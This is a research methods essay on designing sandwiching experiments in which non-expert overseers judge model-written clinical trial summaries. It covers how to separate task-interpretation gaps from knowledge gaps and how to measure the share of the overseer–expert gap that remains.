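An elaboration passes the test if a competent person who has both it and the instruction would know what to accept. "Give the absolute reduction" fails because the reduction depends on how long patients take the drug, so two pharmacists could accept different figures for the same trial. "Give the absolute reduction over the trial's whole follow-up" passes because it specifies the period. The experimenter can check an elaboration by writing pairs of summaries that differ only on the point in question and showing them to experts who did not help write the elaboration. If the experts still disagree about which summary to accept, the elaboration has not resolved that point.

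The benchmark also penalised questions that assumed an unsupported answer. An expert could make the same mistake by requiring the number of patients who must take the drug for one to avoid a stroke, even though neither the clinic nor the field does. The elaboration would then close the gap with an invented requirement.

Sufficiency and leakage have to be checked together. "The absolute reduction is 0.8 percentage points" would pass the sufficiency test, but it gives overseers the answer. Preferably, experts in the field should check sufficiency. For most of its results, IdeaAMBIG used a language model to decide whether a question was sufficient, and the model's decisions matched human ones 85% of the time on a sample of 100. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of cases, but a sandwiching study may have only a few elaborations, and one faulty elaboration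 could affect every verdict in an arm.

Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of supplying the missing details. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to turn 50 incomplete descriptions into full specifications. Without help, 14% of the results were good enough to start building the affected part of the method. When the model also received a statement of the gap and the missing detail, the figure rose to 98%. A smaller study compared programs written from 20 incomplete descriptions with programs written from the completed versions. The share that passed every test rose from 45% to 85%, and the share that implemented the intended detail from 30% to 90%. These results show that missing requirements can be the main obstacle for a system that already has the necessary skill. They are weaker evidence about non-expert overseers, who may lack that skill. Neither study had a comparison group that received a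 domain briefing or irrelevant text of the same length.

### When overseers cannot understand the elaboration

The sufficiency test assumes that the overseer can understand the elaboration. A pharmacist would understand "Report the ARR with its 95% CI", but an overseer with no medical training may not know that ARR stands for absolute risk reduction. If so, the overseer's verdicts will stay the same, and the experimenter will conclude that the gap came from missing knowledge. But the overseer might have applied the same requirement correctly if it had been written in ordinary words, such as "Say how many fewer patients in every 100 had a stroke", in which case the wording made an interpretation gap look like a knowledge gap.

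Plain wording can increase leakage if the writer explains too much. The sentence about every 100 patients describes what should appear on the page without saying how to check the figure or why it matters. This is a good model for other requirements, though it will not always work. Explaining what a confidence interval is without teaching some statistics is hard, so a requirement to report one may have to count as mixed.

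Before the main study, the experimenter can ask people like the intended overseers to apply each requirement to an unrelated subject. One short text might state that the share of trains running late fell by half, and another that it fell from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. Readers who can say which text meets the requirement have understood it, even if they know no medicine. If many choose wrongly, the experts should rewrite the requirement and test it again.

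Comprehension checks in the main study need more care. In the preliminary experiment of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who got more than three comprehension questions about the instructions wrong or averaged less than two minutes per question. Rules like these are reasonable when every arm takes the same check. But if the experimenter drops people who misunderstand the elaboration, only the elaboration arms lose their weakest readers, and those arms will look better even if the text has no effect. The main analysis should therefore include all randomised participants, and the report can also give separate results for those who passed the check.

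### Choosing the overseers

The arms are informative only if the overseers lack the knowledge in the briefing. If overseers in the elaboration arm already know some pharmacology, stating the requirements may close the whole gap, and the researchers would conclude that missing knowledge played no part. Something similar may have happened in the first sandwiching experiment, where Recchia and colleagues found that participants were most accurate on the MMLU questions they answered without consulting the model. This alone is weak evidence that prior knowledge helped, because people would talk longer with the model about harder questions anyway. But the pattern did not appear in the QuALITY data, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand.

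Bowman and colleagues excluded unusually skilled participants after seeing their scores. A better approach is to screen people with a short test of the field, given a few days before the task so that it doesn't prime them. Asking about their background may not be enough. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* recorded whether participants had medical, legal or constructed-language experience, and none of these predicted how much probability they assigned to the right answer. Perhaps the questions were too hard for a little experience to help, or too few participants had any.

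Hard questions also help keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. Before participants in that experiment saw the model's answer, their average odds on the correct option were equivalent to a probability of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. A study of trial summaries could pilot its planted errors on untrained readers and keep the ones they rarely notice. It should also measure general numeracy and balance it across the arms, because someone who cannot subtract 1.2 from 2.0 will miss a wrong risk figure for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

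Overseers may defer to the model even when they have read the right material. In the main experiment, participants knew that the model was usually right. Accepting all its answers would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group achieved after 20 minutes of research per question. Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, and some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. An elaboration could have a similar effect if an overseer finds both risk figures in the summary and takes this as a sign that the figures are correct.

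The researchers should therefore tell overseers in every arm the same thing about the model's reliability and show them the same proportion of flawed summaries. They should also score flawed and sound summaries separately, so that an overseer who approves everything does not appear moderately competent. Internet access must also be the same in every arm, because overseers in the bare-task group could otherwise look up part of the briefing, such as how to calculate a risk reduction.

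### Finding answers with marked errors

Experts' time is expensive, but FindTheFlaws provides answers that experts have already checked. Some of the flawed answers came from models that failed on difficult questions. Others came from models asked to insert errors, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions themselves. Recchia and colleagues also report how many items the experts considered unambiguous and ready to use.

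| Dataset | Contents | Items marked reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical questions | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and flawed solutions to advanced science questions | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed step-by-step solutions to questions about theorems | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
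| CELS | Answers on law, surgery and Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 of 452 |

A drawback of using the reliable items in this design is that experts confirmed the questions are unambiguous, so an elaboration has little to clarify. If non-experts do worse than experts on these items, the likely reason is missing knowledge. This makes the items useful for the leakage check with irrelevant errors, because an elaboration that improves verdicts on them probably does so by some means other than correcting a misreading.

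To use the same material for the main comparison, researchers would have to change the task. For example, they could take an answer about surgery and ask whether it would serve as advice for a patient about to have the operation. The marked factual errors would still be errors, but the new task would add requirements that the exam question did not have, such as saying when to call a doctor. The existing marks do not cover these requirements, so experts would have to judge the answers again under the new instruction.

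## Having experts state their defaults before they judge

An elaboration can show that overseers' verdicts improve, on average, once they know what the experts want, but not why a particular overseer and pharmacist disagreed about a particular summary. To explain that disagreement, researchers have to know what each person thought the task required, and the best time to ask is before either has seen the model's work. Like the five-arm experiment, this second design is a proposal, though researchers have tried parts of it in other fields.

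### Listing, locking and judging

Each pharmacist first reads only the instruction, "Summarise this trial for our prescribers." She lists the points it leaves open and the default she would assume for each. She also notes whether she would reject a summary that departed from the default or only think less of it, because a mild preference cannot explain a rejection. She does not see the trial report yet, because a striking side effect in it would prompt her to list side effects.

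The researchers then lock the list so that nobody can edit it after seeing a summary. Later thoughts go on a separate, timestamped list. The pharmacist receives the trial report and the summaries only after the first list is locked. She judges each summary and gives her reason, as in the elaboration design. The overseers go through the same steps.

An entry has to be specific enough for someone else to apply. For example, "reject if the absolute reduction is missing" is easier to apply than "report the benefit properly", which could be read in many ways. Before locking the list, the researchers can ask what a summary would have to do to violate each entry.

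Two people seldom list the same points, so coders who have not seen the verdicts match the entries. For each point, they record whether the pharmacist and the overseer gave the same default, gave different ones or left the point out. If an overseer lists nothing about risk, experimenters must wait until after the judging to ask whether a relative figure alone would be enough, because asking earlier would tell the overseer where to look.

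For each disagreement, the researchers compare the two defaults on the point that the rejecting judge gave as a reason. If the defaults differ, the disagreement probably came from task interpretation. If they are the same, the likely cause is missing knowledge or carelessness.

### Four disagreements about the trial summaries

The table applies this rule to invented verdicts from the clinic example.

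| Summary | Pharmacist's default | Overseer's default | Who rejects it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the 40% relative reduction | Both measures | Any accurate figure | Pharmacist | Task interpretation |
| Gives 40% relative and 4 points absolute | Both measures, both correct | Both measures, both correct | Pharmacist | Missing knowledge or carelessness |
| Leaves out a dangerous fall in white blood cells | Serious side effects | Serious side effects | Pharmacist | Depends on what each meant by "serious" |
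| Accurate and complete, but two pages long | Any reasonable length | One page | Overseer | Task interpretation |

When the summary gives only the relative reduction, the overseer has applied their default correctly, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily have changed the verdict. When the summary gives a wrong absolute figure, researchers can distinguish missing knowledge from carelessness by asking the overseer, after all the verdicts are in, to work out the absolute reduction from 2.0% and 1.2%. An overseer who cannot do it lacked the knowledge, while one who answers 0.8 points had it and probably never checked the summary.

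The missing side effect is harder to classify because people can use the same word with different defaults in mind. Perhaps the overseer took "serious" to mean "common" and looked for headaches, which a fifth of the patients reported. A clinic could reasonably want the most common side effects, so this would be a difference in interpretation. But if the overseer, like the pharmacist, took "serious" to mean "dangerous" and did not know that a fall in white blood cells is dangerous, the cause was missing knowledge. Asking both for an example of a side effect that counts and one that does not, before the lists are final, should show whether they interpret the word differently.

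The right length for the summary depends on the clinic's private intent. If the clinic wants one page, the overseer was right to reject the summary, but scoring the overseer against the pharmacist's verdicts would count the rejection as an error.

Suppose a summary omits the absolute risk and also gives ten times the correct dose, but an overseer whose list requires only accurate figures approves it. The researchers can ask another pharmacist to judge the summary by the same list. If she rejects it because of the dose, the overseer's default cannot fully explain the approval. Either a clearer instruction or more knowledge would have produced the right verdict, so the researchers should record an overlap.

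### What the lists add to an elaboration

Unlike the randomised elaboration experiment, the lists can show only that a difference in defaults accompanied a disagreement, not that it caused the disagreement. For example, an overseer who listed "any accurate figure" might still approve the summary after learning that both measures must appear. But researchers can use the lists to attribute disagreements item by item and identify which missing requirement matters most. An elaboration arm can then test whether supplying that requirement helps.

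They also show whether the experts share defaults at all. Suppose six of ten pharmacists require both measures and four accept the relative figure alone. On summaries that give only the relative figure, an overseer who approves everything disagrees with 60% of the pharmacists. That looks like a large error, but two pharmacists chosen at random would disagree with each other on such a summary 53% of the time:

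2 × (6/10) × (4/9) ≈ 0.53

The overseer agrees with a randomly chosen pharmacist 40% of the time, and another pharmacist does so 47% of the time, so the expert–novice gap on these summaries is only about 7 points. Most of the overseer's apparent error comes from disagreement among the pharmacists about the standard. Training overseers would not remove that disagreement, which either the profession or the clinic has to settle.

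Agreement doesn't prove that a default is right, either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified selected clauses of the rubrics used by a panel of model judges. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with humans. Pharmacists who trained together could likewise share a default that the clinic would reject.

### Whether experts can say what they assume

The design assumes that pharmacists can write down the defaults they apply, but evidence from surgical teaching suggests that they will leave out a good deal. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research in several fields in which experts describing their work omitted critical information about their judgments and decisions. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering such information.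 The interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and asks about the knowledge and choices behind each step.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts omit when they teach. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps that drew on interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, the same teachers described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

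Three experts is a very small sample, and one who performs the procedure differently from the surgeons behind the list would seem to have forgotten steps. Teaching a manual procedure also differs from stating what a summary should contain. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give a similar figure for complex tasks in general, about 70% of decisions, but it is background in a course description, not a new measurement. Still, a default is a kind of decision, and the surgeons omitted decisions more than anything else.

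Such omissions would bias the sorting towards missing knowledge. In the earlier example, pharmacists reject 20 of 100 summaries because the absolute risk is missing and 10 because it is wrong. If the rejecting pharmacist forgot to list the requirement in 10 of the first 20 cases, neither her list nor the overseer's would mention absolute risk in those cases. A careless coder would treat their defaults as the same and attribute the disagreements to missing knowledge. The results would then show 10 disagreements from interpretation and 20 from missing knowledge, when the true counts are 20 and 10.

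The researchers should therefore use a separate category for rejections whose reasons appear on neither locked list. Many of these rejections will reflect a default the pharmacist had all along, but the evidence for this is weaker because she stated the default only after seeing the summary.

Prompting can reduce the number of requirements that experts forget to list. After the free list, every participant could answer the same broad questions about length, benefits, harms and uncertainty, with the new entries marked as prompted. Combining several experts' lists also helps. If each expert named 44% of the requirements and forgot the rest independently, three would together name 82% (1 − 0.56³). The actual share is probably lower, because what one pharmacist does automatically, her colleagues probably do too, so they are likely to forget the same requirements.

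More fundamentally, people may not use the defaults they state. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their accounts of themselves did not. In one, people afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat speed up before electric shocks but not when they saw pictures of snakes. They later approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, but they did not report less fear of snakes than that group.

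Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments using general theories about what would plausibly cause them. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and fits the theory. On this account, a pharmacist might list absolute risk among their defaults because guidelines recommend it, then accept summaries that leave it out. Wilson and Dunn's later review, *Self-Knowledge*, also holds that people can't access much of their own minds through introspection.

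In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a narrower defense of self-reports, arguing that people can reliably report what they are attending to as they work. They argued that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask for information that people never attended to and so have to infer. They also noted that mental processes become automatic with repetition, leaving fewer steps to report.

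The two papers disagree about what makes a report accurate, but both give reason to distrust an expert's account of a convention she applies without noticing. In an example from Ericsson and Simon, people who merely agree that they broke a problem into smaller goals give weak evidence that they did so. Describing a specific goal that fits the rest of the solution is much stronger evidence. So researchers learn more by asking a pharmacist, while she is judging, what she is checking in this summary than by asking what she generally looks for.

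Researchers can also test the lists against the verdicts. Someone who has not seen a pharmacist's verdicts uses her list to predict them, then predicts them again using a colleague's list. If her own list does no better, it may contain only what any pharmacist would say a good summary needs. A list that predicts well could still be her theory of her own behaviour rather than a direct report of how she judges, as Nisbett and Wilson would point out, but a correct theory is enough for sorting disagreements.

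The same check matters when a weaker model stands in for the non-expert, because a model may not use the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. A few may still have been faulty, but hardly enough to explain rates this low.

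### Criteria that change once people see the work

Even an expert who can state all her defaults may change some of them after reading a few summaries. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine people who build products with language models. The participants chose criteria for a model's outputs and graded some of the outputs as good or bad. All but one worked on extracting names, such as people's and companies', from tweets.

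Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people, for example, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but wanted to require this only of most names after seeing how mixed the outputs were. People also meant different things by the same wording. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one person took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another thought it should extract "Nike" without the symbol.

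Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people, most of whom worked on a task the researchers supplied. A pharmacist who has read trial summaries for years has probably seen most of the ways they go wrong, so her criteria may be more settled, though a language model can make mistakes that her colleagues never would.

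Newer work also finds that criteria change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria from comparing pairs of outputs. The added criteria included evidence, reproducible methods and avoiding needless detail. These seem to address faults that the original rubric writers had not anticipated, but the themes are only a rough guide because the researchers used a language model to compare the rubrics.

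Some changes in the lists matter more than others. A pharmacist who adds absolute risk after reading a summary without it has probably remembered something she always wanted, so the change corrects an incomplete list. If she began by requiring all the serious side effects and now accepts most of them, she has lowered her standard to fit what the model produces, which means she judged early summaries by a stricter standard than late ones.

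A practice round can reduce both problems. The pharmacists would judge summaries of another trial before writing their lists, which would give them a chance to notice what they care about. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants recommended looking at at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. Practice suits experts better than overseers, because overseers could pick up the field's conventions from the better examples.

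Repeating a few summaries near the end of the main task can reveal whether an expert's standards shifted during it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar control. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, and one idea appeared in both. The researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea from their other ratings in the second wave. This assumes that the person's standard moved by the same amount for every idea. A pharmacist could become stricter about side effects but not about risk figures, so a study of summaries would need a repeated item for each important convention.

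Locking the lists is still necessary because people may not realise their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, while people in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. A pharmacist who writes her list after judging might similarly list defaults that changed while she was judging, sincerely believing she had held them from the start.

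### When stating a default changes the verdict

Asking experts to state their defaults in advance can change how they judge, an effect known as reactivity. Ericsson and Simon argued that putting thoughts into words changes a person's thinking only when the instructions ask for something the person would not otherwise attend to. Writing the lists requires experts to do this. A pharmacist who has just written "both measures" may look for them in every summary, although she would ordinarily have let some omissions pass.

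She may also feel bound by what she wrote. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Overseers who are asked what an instruction leaves open could also infer that something important is missing and read more carefully.

A study can correct for this by randomly assigning a second group of experts to judge the same summaries without stating their defaults first. Suppose pharmacists who wrote lists reject 18 of the 20 summaries that lack the absolute risk, while pharmacists who wrote none reject 12. Writing the lists then probably caused about 6 of the 18 rejections, allowing for noise in expert verdicts, and a study that used only the first group would overstate how much of the ordinary gap comes from interpretation. A second group of overseers who write no lists would show whether writing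 lists changed the overseers' verdicts too.

The reference verdicts should come from the pharmacists who didn't list their defaults, because sandwiching compares overseers with experts judging as they normally would. The verdicts of those who did list them may be closer to what the profession would want after reflection, so the researchers should report both sets. The pharmacists without lists should also give their reasons only after they have judged everything, because explaining earlier verdicts could change later ones, just as listing defaults could.

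### Paired summaries

Researchers can also find out which conventions matter to a judge without asking, by using pairs of summaries like those that check whether an elaboration is sufficient. In one pair, the summaries differ only in whether they give the absolute reduction. If pharmacists accept only the summary that includes it, they require that figure, whether or not they could have said so. If overseers accept both summaries, they do not require it.

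Different judges should see the two versions, or the same judge should see them far apart among other summaries. Seeing them side by side would reveal what the test is about. It would also make a preference look like a requirement, since a judge who finds a relative figure acceptable may still prefer the fuller summary. Another pair, with one correct and one incorrect absolute figure, tests knowledge. A judge who requires the figure but accepts both versions did not notice the error.

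The pairs resemble anchoring vignettes, a technique from survey research. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) wanted to compare how much influence people in different countries had over their government. People's ratings of their own influence were hard to interpret because "a lot of say" could mean different things in different places. Respondents also used the same scale to rate several fictional people, each described in a few sentences. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings showed how people used the scale.

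In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Mexicans reported having less say in government than the Chinese did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party. The order reversed when King and colleagues corrected the self-ratings by comparing each one with the same person's ratings of the fictional characters. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below that of a character who cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares about his problem and suffers in silence.

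A sandwiching study that uses quality scores could apply the method directly. Suppose an overseer scores two fixed example summaries 3 and 5 out of 5 and a new summary 4. A pharmacist scores the same examples 1 and 3 and the new summary 2. Their scores for the new summary differ by two points, but both judges place it between the examples, so they differ only in how strictly they use the scale.

The method assumes that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for every item and that everyone understands the fixed examples in the same way, apart from random error. The second assumption often fails when overseers do not know a convention. If one example gives both measures of risk and the other gives only the relative figure, an overseer may see no difference in quality. King and colleagues treat ties like this as lost information. In a sandwiching study, the tie would be evidence that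 the overseer does not share the pharmacist's standard.

Pairs don't rely on self-report, but each pair tests only one convention that the researchers already suspect matters. The locked lists are a good source of conventions to test, and so are the reasons pharmacists give for rejections that couldn't be predicted from any of the lists.

### Adjudicating disagreements afterwards

In adjudication, someone examines disagreements after they occur and decides whether the standard allows more than one answer. This requires no advance statements or specially written summaries. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, did this for lawyers' decisions about which documents a party to a lawsuit must hand over. Reviewers often disagree about whether a document is responsive, meaning within the scope of the other side's request, and some people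 had concluded from this that responsiveness was a matter of opinion.

Grossman and Cormack first showed that disagreement alone does not support that conclusion. They gave 11 volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in the field, a picture of 25 letter T's and asked which were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. Some pairs of volunteers agreed on only 12% of the letters. Yet every T had a correct answer, and the volunteers' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

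For the main study, Grossman and Cormack used seven mock requests from a 2009 research exercise. Law students and contract lawyers had reviewed 49,285 documents, and participating teams could appeal against their decisions. Each request had a senior lawyer who wrote its guidelines and decided its appeals. Together, these lawyers reversed the reviewer in 2,652 of 2,976 appeals (89%). Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 reversed decisions of each kind for each request. One of them reread every document in this sample and classed it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable.

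| Senior lawyer's final decision | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% (84–91%) | 8% (5–11%) | 4% (2–7%) |
| Non-responsive | 89% (85–92%) | 3% (2–6%) | 8% (5–12%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Grossman and Cormack had expected most of the documents to be arguable and were surprised that so few were. One clear case was an email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively, judged under a request about destroying documents. An arguable one discussed deleting redundant copies of a list, which might or might not count as destruction. Grossman and Cormack concluded that human error caused the great majority of the disagreements.

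This does not mean that task interpretation is usually unimportant. The standard for each decision was the request plus detailed guidelines that elaborated on it. One set of guidelines, for example, excluded jokes about football unless they mentioned a particular player, team or game. Without such rules, the right decision would probably have been arguable for more of the documents. Grossman and Cormack's "human error" also covers reviewers who misread the guidelines, lacked the knowledge to apply them or were tired, so adjudication can show that the standard settles a case without showing why the reviewer got it wrong.

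The adjudicators were not entirely independent, because both had taken part in the exercise and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one request. She reconsidered ten of her own difficult decisions without seeing how anyone had coded them before. She repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. Cormack had disagreed with her about these documents or found them arguable, which is why they were chosen, so the result is weak evidence of her usual reliability. But it shows that expert verdicts on difficult cases can change even when the written standard stays the same.

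In a sandwiching experiment, an adjudicator could classify each disagreement twice, first with only the original instruction and then with the elaboration. Some summaries would be arguable under the instruction but clearly unacceptable under the elaboration, which suggests that the disagreement came from task interpretation. If a summary is clearly unacceptable both times, the overseer probably lacked knowledge, was careless or misread a clear instruction. If it is still arguable with the elaboration, the standard remains unclear.

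The adjudicator has to be an expert to recognise factual errors, which brings back the problem of unstated defaults. A pharmacist may find the missing absolute risk clearly unacceptable even under the bare instruction, because she does not notice that the requirement is her own. Asking her to write the best argument for each verdict before choosing a category would make this less likely, since she would have to consider how someone without her training might read the instruction.

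## Measuring how much of the gap remains

To compare the arms, researchers need a number for how far each text brings overseers towards the experts. Let E be the experts' score, N0 the overseers' score on the bare task and N1 the overseers' score with the elaboration. Then:

share of the gap remaining = (E − N1) / (E − N0)

The share is 1 if the elaboration changes nothing and 0 if the overseers match the experts. It can exceed 1, because guidance sometimes makes judgments worse, and it falls below 0 if the overseers do better than the experts.

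The rest of this section uses the following invented scores. Each score is the percentage of trial summaries on which a group agrees with the expert reference.

| Group | Score | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers, bare task | 60% | 100% |
| Overseers, elaboration only | 70% | 64% |
| Overseers, briefing only | 66% | 79% |
| Overseers, both texts | 82% | 21% |
| Experts | 88% | 0% |

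With the elaboration, 18 of the gap's 28 points remain, or 64%. The example assumes that overseers who read the length-matched text also score 60%. If they scored differently in a real study, their score should replace N0, since the length-matched arm is the fairer comparison.

The elaboration closed 36% of the gap, calculated as (N1 − N0) / (E − N0), or one minus the share remaining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined a ratio of this form as "performance gap recovered". Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the gap those models closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)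 still uses this formula.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied the ratio to judges. Only the expert judge could read the text that the questions were about. With language models as judges, debate recovered 60% of the gap between the naive judge and the expert. The researchers had created that gap by withholding information, so they already knew what it consisted of. In open-ended work, the same 60% could come from a better understanding of the task, more knowledge or both.

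A ratio also doesn't show how large the gap is. Closing 36% of the gap may justify rewriting a clinic's instructions if the gap is 28 points, but probably not if it is 3 points. Researchers should report the scores alongside the ratio.

### When the two texts work together

Overseers score 60% with neither text, 66% with only the briefing, 70% with only the elaboration, and 82% with both. The elaboration therefore adds 10 points for overseers without the briefing and 16 for those who have it. The briefing adds 6 points alone and 12 after the elaboration. Together, the two texts add 22 points, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate gains.

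The other 6 points are the interaction between the texts. They come from errors that overseers can correct only with both texts, like the missing fall in white blood cells, so they can't be attributed to either text alone. A researcher could therefore report task interpretation's share as 36% (10 of 28 points) or 57% (16 of 28) from the same data, depending on which text comes first.

Economists often meet this problem when they divide an outcome among several causes. One solution is to average over every possible order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain the method, which Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The contributions always add up to the total, and a factor that never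 changes the outcome gets nothing. For the trial summaries:

- elaboration: (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points, or 46% of the gap
- briefing: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points, or 32%
- unexplained: 88 − 82 = 6 points, or 21%

With two texts, averaging gives each of them half of the 6-point interaction. Giving half to interpretation is a reasonable accounting rule, not an experimental result, but a reader who sees only "46%" could easily mistake it for one.

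The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to study wage gaps, can keep the interaction separate. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes a version with three parts. One comes from differences in characteristics such as education, another from differences in how much each group earns for those characteristics, and the third from both differences occurring together. The sizes of the parts depend on which group is the starting point, as they do here. If we start from the bare task, the 22 points divide into 10 for the elaboration, 6 for the briefing and 6 for the interaction. If we start from overseers who have both texts and take one away, the points divide into 16 for the elaboration, 12 for the briefing and minus 6 for the interaction.

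The analogy is imperfect because wage studies usually compare existing groups, whereas the experimenter here assigns the texts at random. But it suggests a sensible way to report the result: 10 points from the elaboration alone, 6 from the briefing alone, 6 from their interaction and 6 unexplained. Readers can then average over the orders themselves.

Even the interaction is a net figure. If neither text causes new errors, it equals the errors that need both texts to correct minus the errors that either text alone can correct. The scores in the table are consistent with 6 points of the first kind and none of the second, with 9 and 3, or with at most 12 and 6, since the briefing alone corrects only 6 points. Comparing the arms separately for each type of planted error would help narrow this range.

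The share of the gap that an instruction closes also depends on the mix of errors. In the earlier case, pharmacists rejected 20 summaries for omitting the absolute risk and 10 for getting it wrong, and a sentence requiring both measures closed two-thirds of the gap. With 10 omissions and 20 wrong figures, the same sentence given to the same overseers would close one-third. Researchers who plant the errors themselves therefore partly determine the share. It can describe a field's ordinary work only if the summaries contain errors in roughly their ordinary proportions.

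### What leakage does to the result

Suppose the experts find and remove several factual sentences from the elaboration, and a new group of overseers scores 66% instead of 70%. The elaboration now closes 6 of the 28 points instead of 10, so the share of the gap remaining rises from 64% to 79%. If the researchers had tested only the original version, they would have credited task interpretation with 4 points that came from facts.

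The removed sentences might also have helped overseers understand the requirements. The comprehension test on an unrelated subject, late trains, can check for this. If readers apply the shorter elaboration to that subject as well as the full one, the drop is more likely due to lost knowledge.

Leakage affects some comparisons less than others. If the briefing already contained the removed facts, overseers who read both texts still score 82%. The elaboration still adds 16 points after the briefing, and its average gain over the two orders falls only from 13 to 11. The gain after the briefing is therefore a useful check when researchers suspect leakage, but it includes the interaction and so cannot replace the gain from the elaboration alone. Leaked knowledge that the briefing lacks can also still inflate it.

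### How precise the share can be

Each score in the formula is an estimate, so the measured gap between experts and overseers is noisy. Because the formula divides by this gap, the share can become very large or change sign if the gap happens to be measured as too small.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that the statistician Fieller developed. For any candidate share r, the researchers calculate (E − N1) − r(E − N0). This would be zero, apart from noise, if r were the true share. The 95% interval contains every r for which

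|(E − N1) − r(E − N0)| ≤ 1.96 × √(V1 − 2rC + r²V0)

V1 and V0 are the variances of the two gaps. C is their covariance, which is positive because both gaps use the same expert score.

With 200 independent judgments from the experts and from each of the two overseer arms, the estimate that 64% of the gap remains has an interval from about 38% to 97%. The elaboration might therefore have closed more than 60% of the gap or almost none of it. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side would require roughly 1,580 judgments per group.

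Not all of those judgments have to come from experts. The expert score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its noise cancels out. In this example, that noise accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the share. A study with 400 expert judgments and about 1,800 in each overseer arm would be nearly as precise as one with 1,580 in every group. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) confirms that Fieller's method works with samples of different sizes. The experts who supply the reference are an additional cost.

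The interaction is harder to measure because it combines the noise of four arms. With 200 judgments in each, the estimate of 6 points has an interval from about −7 to 19. The researchers would need about 1,800 judgments per arm for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. A smaller study can still show that the two texts together help, but it will provide little evidence about how much of the improvement to attribute to each.

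#### When the gap is too small

If the experts had scored 68% instead of 88%, 200 judgments per group would be too few to distinguish their 8-point lead from zero. Fieller's method would then give an unbounded interval, so the data would be compatible with arbitrarily large shares. Franz explains that a reliable method must allow unbounded intervals, because any method that always gives a finite one can be wrong far more often than its stated 5%. Discarding the unbounded cases and reporting the rest creates the same problem. Researchers who cannot establish a clear gap should report the differences in points and leave out the share.

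Medical researchers have had similar trouble with the "proportion mediated", the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* cites a simulation in which this proportion was unstable with fewer than 500 participants. That threshold may not apply to randomised arms, but the cause of the instability is similar. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, one estimate of the proportion was 38.1%, with an interval from −65.6% to 77.1%, because the total effect was close to zero.

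#### Judgments that are not independent

The calculations above assume that all judgments are independent. In practice, each overseer judges many summaries, and a careless overseer will make mistakes on many of them. If each person judges m summaries and any two of their judgments have a correlation of c, the variance of the group's score is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be if the judgments were independent.

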